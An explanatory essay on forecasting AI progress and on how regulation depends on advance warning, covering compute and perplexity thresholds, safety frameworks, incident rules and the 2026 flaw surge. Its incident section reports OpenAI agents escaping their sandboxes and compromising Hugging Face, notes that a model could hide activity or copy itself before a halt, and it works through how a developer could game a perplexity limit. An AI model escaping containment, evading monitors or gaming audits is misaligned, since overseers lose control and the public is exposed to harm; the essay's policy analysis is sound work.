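| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

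The first row gives the earliest date partly because the model allows for AI speeding up research further. When the authors also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2, the date moved later because those runs were accelerating more slowly. The first two methods use METR's estimate or the recent pace of progress, and the last two use reports from Anthropic or its staff, so most of the evidence for 2027 comes from one company.

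Not everyone was surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a speed-up for months and that forecasters should have believed them. But he also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the total speed-up is 1.3, METR's low figure, and 80% of it is due to AI, the AI-driven part is about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's range. The new timelines therefore depend heavily on METR's central estimate.

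### What outsiders could have seen

An outsider who followed the public ECI would have been much less surprised. The record rose from 155.1 at the end of 2025 to 174 on 9 November 2026, a pace of 22 points a year. That is about 1.4 times the 15.5 points a year that Cotra used for her forecast, or 1.2 times without the three points that Epoch AI's change of method may have added. Either figure could reflect a temporary surge.

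Forecasters had already faced that choice in the spring, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview jumped well ahead of the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* and Todd both raised the possibility that unusually high compute explained the jump and that it would not last. Todd also thought then that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no change in pace, but the unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain.

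In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had already passed that level. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The AI Futures Project published its August forecasts without this information, so its model's 4% partly reflects how little outsiders knew.

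This case fits poorly with the idea that a total is easier to forecast than its parts. Public scores were only a few months ahead of trend, yet news from one laboratory led the most bullish forecaster to move his date for a Superhuman AI Researcher a year or more earlier, because it changed his estimate of how fast overall capability will grow.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Surveys of Anthropic's staff had shown large gains long before METR's report, but forecasters disagreed about how to interpret them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and argued that the report's staff survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Code output is no better a guide. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many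 lines of code per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates their productivity.

Even an accurate figure for researchers' speed would not directly give the speed of progress. Progress also depends on growth in training compute, and researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress:

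1. If algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms normally contribute twice as much as compute, 2.5 times is enough. She uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
2. If labour and compute for experiments are equally important in finding better algorithms, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour. A factor of 2 to 3 then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.
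3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. This raises her estimate to about 10.

She calls the result very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. A tenfold speed-up means each researcher does ten days of work in one day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

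Anthropic had earlier drawn a very different conclusion. When its staff reported a fourfold gain, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt replied that a fortyfold speed-up would do much more than double progress. In one version of his model, progress in algorithms is proportional to

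labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The table shows the results of this formula if research compute stays unchanged and if algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally to progress. It does not account for easy ideas running out.

| Speed-up of researchers | Progress in algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| 10× | 3.5× | 2.3× |
| 40× | 7.6× | 4.3× |

On these assumptions, a forecaster who accepted the fourfold figure in the spring should already have expected a substantial acceleration, while one who accepted Anthropic's conversion would have seen little reason to expect one.

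Tadepalli (2026) uses the same formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* to dispute METR's 80%. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to give them proportionally more compute for experiments, and that compute also contributes to the acceleration. If labour and research compute grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration does not rebut this argument, because experiments use a separate share of the chips. Research compute's contribution matters for timelines because a company can't keep increasing that compute faster than the industry can build data centres.

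### When progress speeds itself up

In most of the trends discussed so far, being ahead of schedule this year does not make next year's progress faster. AI research may be different, because a better model can help build its successor. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before, and a milestone is four years away at the old pace. The table shows how long the wait would be if each further year's worth of old-pace progress changed the pace by a fixed percentage.

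| Effect of each year's worth of progress on the pace | Wait |
|---|---|
| Slows it by 20% | 39 months |
| None | 24 months |
| Speeds it up by 10% | 20 months |
| Speeds it up by 50% | 12 months |

The present pace is the same in every row, so measuring it more precisely would not tell a forecaster which row to use. She needs to know how the pace responds to better models, and there is about a year of data on that, much of it secret. Cotra considers strong compounding a reasonable default, and a simple extrapolation from it would put superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, METR's detailed analysis of possible bottlenecks is redacted.

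Feedback also reduces the benefit of averaging across laboratories, which keeps the overall trend steady. Once a laboratory's lead helps it advance faster, the frontier depends increasingly on that one company. Rivals can still copy its methods or buy access to its models, which would spread the acceleration across the industry. Either way, forecasting errors for individual laboratories would become more closely related and cancel out less in a forecast for the whole field.

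### Extrapolation and its critics

When a forecast misses, the AI Futures Project keeps extrapolating but changes the slope, the target or the strength of the feedback. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't do at all, he thinks forecasters should estimate the task's difficulty, using the human brain as a guide. A score that has always been close to zero gives no useful slope. As a warning, he reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do, which doesn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

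Erdil's own estimate starts from the brain's roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. A person lives about a billion seconds by age 30, so 10²⁴ FLOP should be enough to train a comparable AI with the right algorithm. The largest training runs had already passed that level, so only the algorithm was missing. He assumes that finding it will take between the total compute already spent (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP) and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, with every order of magnitude equally likely. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives about a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

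This approach also combines a trend with a target, and its target is even more uncertain than a time horizon. Its advantage is that it predicts which tasks AI will automate first. Erdil expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than many economists thought, because evolution has had much less time to perfect it than sight or movement. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit that prediction, although anyone extending the trend on FrontierMath would also have expected rapid progress.

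Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more basic objection to biological anchors. He expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, as the aeroplane did to forecasts of flight based on earlier machines. He also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought researchers would look for another approach if the existing one was going to take until the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was right about the date, but no such paradigm has appeared, because reasoning models are too small a change to count.

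These views differ on what AI will be able to do when the time horizon reaches 2,000 hours. Someone who extrapolates the trend would expect the horizon to reach that length in about mid-2028, or sooner with feedback, and would expect AI to be doing most AI research by then. On Erdil's view, AI could reach 2,000 hours on software tasks while still failing at tasks with little training data or no easy way to check success. Performance on some of those tasks could then rise from near zero to human level within a year or two. If a decisive insight is missing, AI might reach 2,000 hours and still need human researchers to supply the ideas. The insight might also arrive next month, while the horizon is still far below 2,000 hours. A constant 10% chance of the insight each year would give a median wait of 6.6 years, however much the ECI had already risen.

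## What this means for rules that depend on advance warning

Forecasts of AI matter most to people who need time to prepare. A regulator may need a year to hire testers, and a company may need longer to secure its data centres against spies. What they need to forecast, if anything, depends on the rule. Legislators need a forecast of an aggregate trend to set a limit on training compute. A company that promises new safeguards before its models can help someone make a weapon needs a forecast of one ability in its own models. A duty to report accidents requires no forecast.

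### Compute thresholds

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. Compute is the most concrete of several grounds for putting a model in this category, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which also cover safety frameworks and incident reporting.

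In July 2024, only one model available in the EU had officially crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, though perhaps a handful of others had crossed it without their developers disclosing it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) extrapolates how many released models will exceed each compute threshold.

| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
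| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The top of each range is about three times the bottom, but an agency could still plan with it, because even the lowest figure for 10²⁵ is more than three times the number of models in 2025. The number of models the laws cover will differ from these counts, because the laws have other conditions too. The same study also considers a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Its median forecast under that threshold is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

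A fixed compute threshold goes out of date at a fairly predictable rate. In July 2025, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP still covered all frontier models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that in November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold at the same level. He put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher, and warned of costs for smaller developers. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows a hundredfold in 2.9 years, so legislators can estimate when a threshold will stop applying only to frontier models.

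It is much harder to foresee what a model below the threshold will be able to do. Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a developer can get the same ability with 10²⁵ FLOP after

1 / log₁₀ g years

That is one year if g is 10, which was Anson Ho's overall guess. His range runs from 2, which gives 3.3 years, to 50, which gives seven months. Legislators can therefore forecast how many models will be above a threshold much better than how long dangerous models will stay above it.

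Reasoning models weakened the thresholds further, since GPT-5 took less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. California's definition includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a company can still improve a model's results by using more compute for each answer, which doesn't count toward the threshold.

### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories instead limit how well their models predict text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The measure is perplexity, or e^L, where L is the pretraining loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of 7.4, so the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Laboratories would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross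 each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on compute, because better algorithms and data also lower perplexity. A commenter from METR quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred it for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Loss is also unusually easy to forecast, as OpenAI showed with GPT-4, so a lab could often tell early in a training run whether the model would cross the limit.

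OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal a week later and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

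On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, the most important being that it leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3, which scored 149, also had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as one on the ECI, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal 19 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5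 while allowing the more capable o3.

A forecaster who watched only loss would therefore have missed most of the 2024 trend break. Loss is sometimes more informative, though. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) see a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so in OpenAI's published figures.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen and his co-authors give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token with a Z in it, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be very capable. An auditor would notice that, but might not notice a milder version:

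- A developer trains its model to give a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ to a symbol that makes up one token in a thousand.
- Those tokens add about 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 to the average loss, which rises from 2.0 to 2.1.
- Under the 2020 scaling law, in which loss falls with the 0.05th power of compute, the model now looks as if it had 1/2.7 of its actual training compute (1.05²⁰ = 2.7).

Auditors could catch such tricks by inspecting the training data or by retraining the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They would have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective for honest reasons and ended up with worse perplexity.

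The third objection is that limiting only pretraining will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and grading systems on which it trains models) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people worry about, but nobody can predict them as precisely as loss.

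A limit could also make progress less predictable. While it was in force, laboratories would keep discovering better algorithms that they could not fully use. If a limit held the frontier still for a year while unused ideas worth ten ECI points accumulated, the frontier could rise by ten points in the few weeks after the limit ended, turning a smooth trend into a jump. Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, partly from AI itself, which would make the jump larger. Larsen and colleagues also think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become Superhuman AI Researchers with post-training alone. They still favour the proposal, because a delay is useful even if some catching up follows, and laboratories could amend a standard once they had one.

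### Thresholds for particular abilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require new safeguards. These thresholds track danger more directly than a FLOP count does, but the company has to anticipate when a model will reach one. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, explicitly requires developers who sign it to make this forecast. They must divide risks into tiers and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts, but they have to explain their assumptions. A sample framework from METR (2025), based mainly on the code, has a section for these estimates.

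Companies had made similar forecasts before the code existed, and two of them came true:

- In February 2025, when OpenAI released its deep research agent, it wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats and would probably cross that threshold soon. In July it applied the corresponding safeguards to ChatGPT agent.
- In the same month Anthropic wrote, on releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need a higher level of protection. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with that protection.

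These companies did better than the respondents to AI Digest's survey, who gave OpenAI's change of rating a 30% chance. They could test unreleased models and knew what they were about to train. But the warnings came only five and three months ahead, and neither included a numerical probability, so they can't be scored. Both companies also acted as a precaution, without having established that their models had crossed the threshold. A forecaster would have had to predict when each company would stop being sure its model was safe, which may be well before the model has the ability.

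Developers send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets a summary at most, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether the new estimates prove accurate. The AI Office could check, and it would learn more from a full range than from a single date. Suppose a developer expects to reach the next tier in 24 months, with an 80% range of 12 to 48 months, and a safeguard takes 18 months to build. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 30% chance that the developer will reach that tier before the safeguard is ready, even if work on it starts today. If the AI Office saw only the 24-month estimate, it would expect the safeguard to be ready six months early.

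Success on a long task can rise from near zero to a high rate within a year or two, so a framework also needs a warning level well below the threshold, preferably one based on performance on the separate steps of the task.

### Rules that need no forecast

Some rules apply when a company takes a particular step, whatever its models can do by then. Developers who sign the EU code send the AI Office a report on a model's risks before they put it on the market. Other rules apply after something has gone wrong. According to the law firm BCLP, developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat.

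A Massachusetts proposal would instead require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. This works without predicting specific abilities, but whoever sets the interval is implicitly forecasting the pace of progress. The frontier rises by 4.7 points between evaluations at 14 ECI points a year, and by 7.3 at 2026's pace of 22 points a year. To avoid falling more than five points behind at the faster pace, evaluators would have to come about every 11 weeks.

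OpenAI paused work twice in 2026, each time after an incident. In August its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September another agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", as Altman and Brockman put it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

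OpenAI could stop without predicting the month of the escape or which model would escape. But someone had to notice the escape, and the harm done before the halt had to be tolerable. A stop condition offers much less protection against a model that can hide what it is doing, or copy itself elsewhere, before anyone orders a halt.

Governments react more slowly than companies. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered new safety rules after a series of incidents. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His officials published recommendations in November, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists. They include giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown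 and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. This was fast for a government, but these were still only recommendations, and by then there had been dozens of incidents.

### How early work must begin

Suppose officials need 18 months to set up a safeguard, such as a laboratory that can test models for help with biological weapons, and want it ready by the time the frontier reaches a score 30 ECI points above today's record. At 15 points a year, that would take 24 months, so they could wait six months before starting. But the forecast could be off by 10 points, which is 8 months at this pace. An error of that size is realistic, since Cotra missed by 5 points over one year and the old trend line missed by 14 over two. If the frontier reaches that score in 16 months instead of 24, the laboratory will be two months late even if work starts today.

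To allow for an error of this size, work has to begin

18 + 8 = 26 months

before the forecast date, when the frontier is still 32.5 points below the target. If 8 months is the standard deviation of the error, and errors follow a bell curve, an early start buys the following protection.

| Work begins before the forecast date | Chance of being ready in time | Average time between completion and need |
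|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 50% | None |
| 26 months | 84% | 8 months |
| 31 months | 95% | 13 months |
| 37 months | 99% | 19 months |

The best row depends on the costs. If each month of delay costs L and each month of having an unused laboratory costs E, officials should aim for a chance of being ready of

L / (L + E)

If a month without protection is nine times as bad as a month of protection that isn't needed yet, they should aim for a 90% chance of being ready in time, which means starting 28 months ahead. If the two are equally bad, they should start 18 months ahead and accept that they will be late half the time.

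This calculation assumes officials know which score corresponds to the dangerous ability. If they are also unsure of that score by 10 points, and the two errors are unrelated, the combined error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. That is equivalent to 11 months, so the 26-month start becomes 29 months.

A trend break like the one Epoch AI found in 2024 would be a bigger problem. If the pace doubled to 30 points a year just after officials had started work 32.5 points below the target, the frontier would reach the target in 13 months and the laboratory would be five months late. To have the laboratory ready in time despite a doubling, officials would have to start 45 points below the target, or three years ahead at the old pace. Few governments will pay for something three years before they expect to need it, so there is good reason to look for safeguards that take less than 18 months to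 put in place.

### The software flaws of 2026

The surge in discovered software flaws in 2026 shows that people can be right about a trend and still be unprepared. The best score on the hacking benchmark Cybench had more than doubled during 2025, so anyone following it had reason to expect AI to find many more flaws. But a software company could not have predicted from any benchmark how many reports it would get, or in which month.

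By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Even a planner who had expected 50% more flaws than in 2025 would have prepared for fewer than 75,000 in the whole year.

The total was also a poor guide for individual companies. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). That is over twelve times the monthly average of its busiest previous year. If a manager there had correctly forecast that the industry's total would double, and had doubled the team, the team would have had less than a sixth of the capacity it needed in October, assuming people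 fixed flaws at the old pace.

Being late is costly because unfixed flaws pile up. Suppose a group of maintainers can fix 100 flaws a month and usually gets 80 reports. Then reports double to 160, and it takes the group a year to double its capacity:

- During that year, the backlog grows by 60 a month, to 720.
- Afterwards the group can fix 200 a month, which leaves 40 a month for the backlog.
- Clearing the backlog takes another 18 months.

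If the group had started expanding six months before the surge, the backlog would have peaked at 360 and taken nine months to clear. Real maintainers seem to be early in this process. In a public ledger of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

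AI can also help with the repairs. Brockman has described a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help defenders. OpenAI expects models from elsewhere, including open ones that anyone can download, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. The length of this window therefore depends partly on an aggregate trend, the lag between the best models and the ones attackers can easily get. Defenders can't tell from that trend which flaw will matter most. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, and several large organizations temporarily limited access to their sites. Those organizations could plan how to restrict access quickly, even though they could not have planned for those two flaws.

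### What each kind of preparation costs

The best argument for planning on trends is that some safeguards take too long to build after an incident. Nobody can train a team of biosecurity testers in the 24 hours that California allows for an urgent report. Officials can use even a forecast with an eight-month error to decide whether to hire this year or in five years, and they don't need to know which laboratory will cause the problem.

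Relying on a trend that turns out to be wrong can mean spending money years too early or building the wrong thing. A legal threshold can also stay in force after the reasons for it are gone. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 partly addresses this by making companies disclose evidence about risks, which lawmakers can use when writing later rules. But collecting evidence takes time, and a lawmaker who waits for it is in effect betting that progress won't speed up in the meantime.

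Preparing for surprises means paying for shutdown systems, spare staff and rehearsals that may go unused, but these preparations don't have to match a particular forecast. Suppose a reserve team costs $10 million a year and would cut the damage from a serious incident by $200 million. It pays for itself if such incidents happen more than once every 20 years, whatever model or flaw causes them. Officials still need a forecast, but only of the overall rate of incidents. If they overestimate it, they waste $10 million a year. If the reserve is useless against the incident that happens, they lose the $200 million as well, and for the most extreme risks there might be no second chance to prepare.

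Officials can reduce the harm from both mistakes by dividing a long project into stages. Suppose the first six months of the 18-month project are spent on design and recruitment and use 5% of the budget. Officials can start that stage 26 months before the forecast date and wait until 20 months before to spend the rest, when they will have six more months of data on the trend. If progress has stalled, they have lost 5% of the budget. If it has sped up, they can begin construction at once, with only 12 months of work left.
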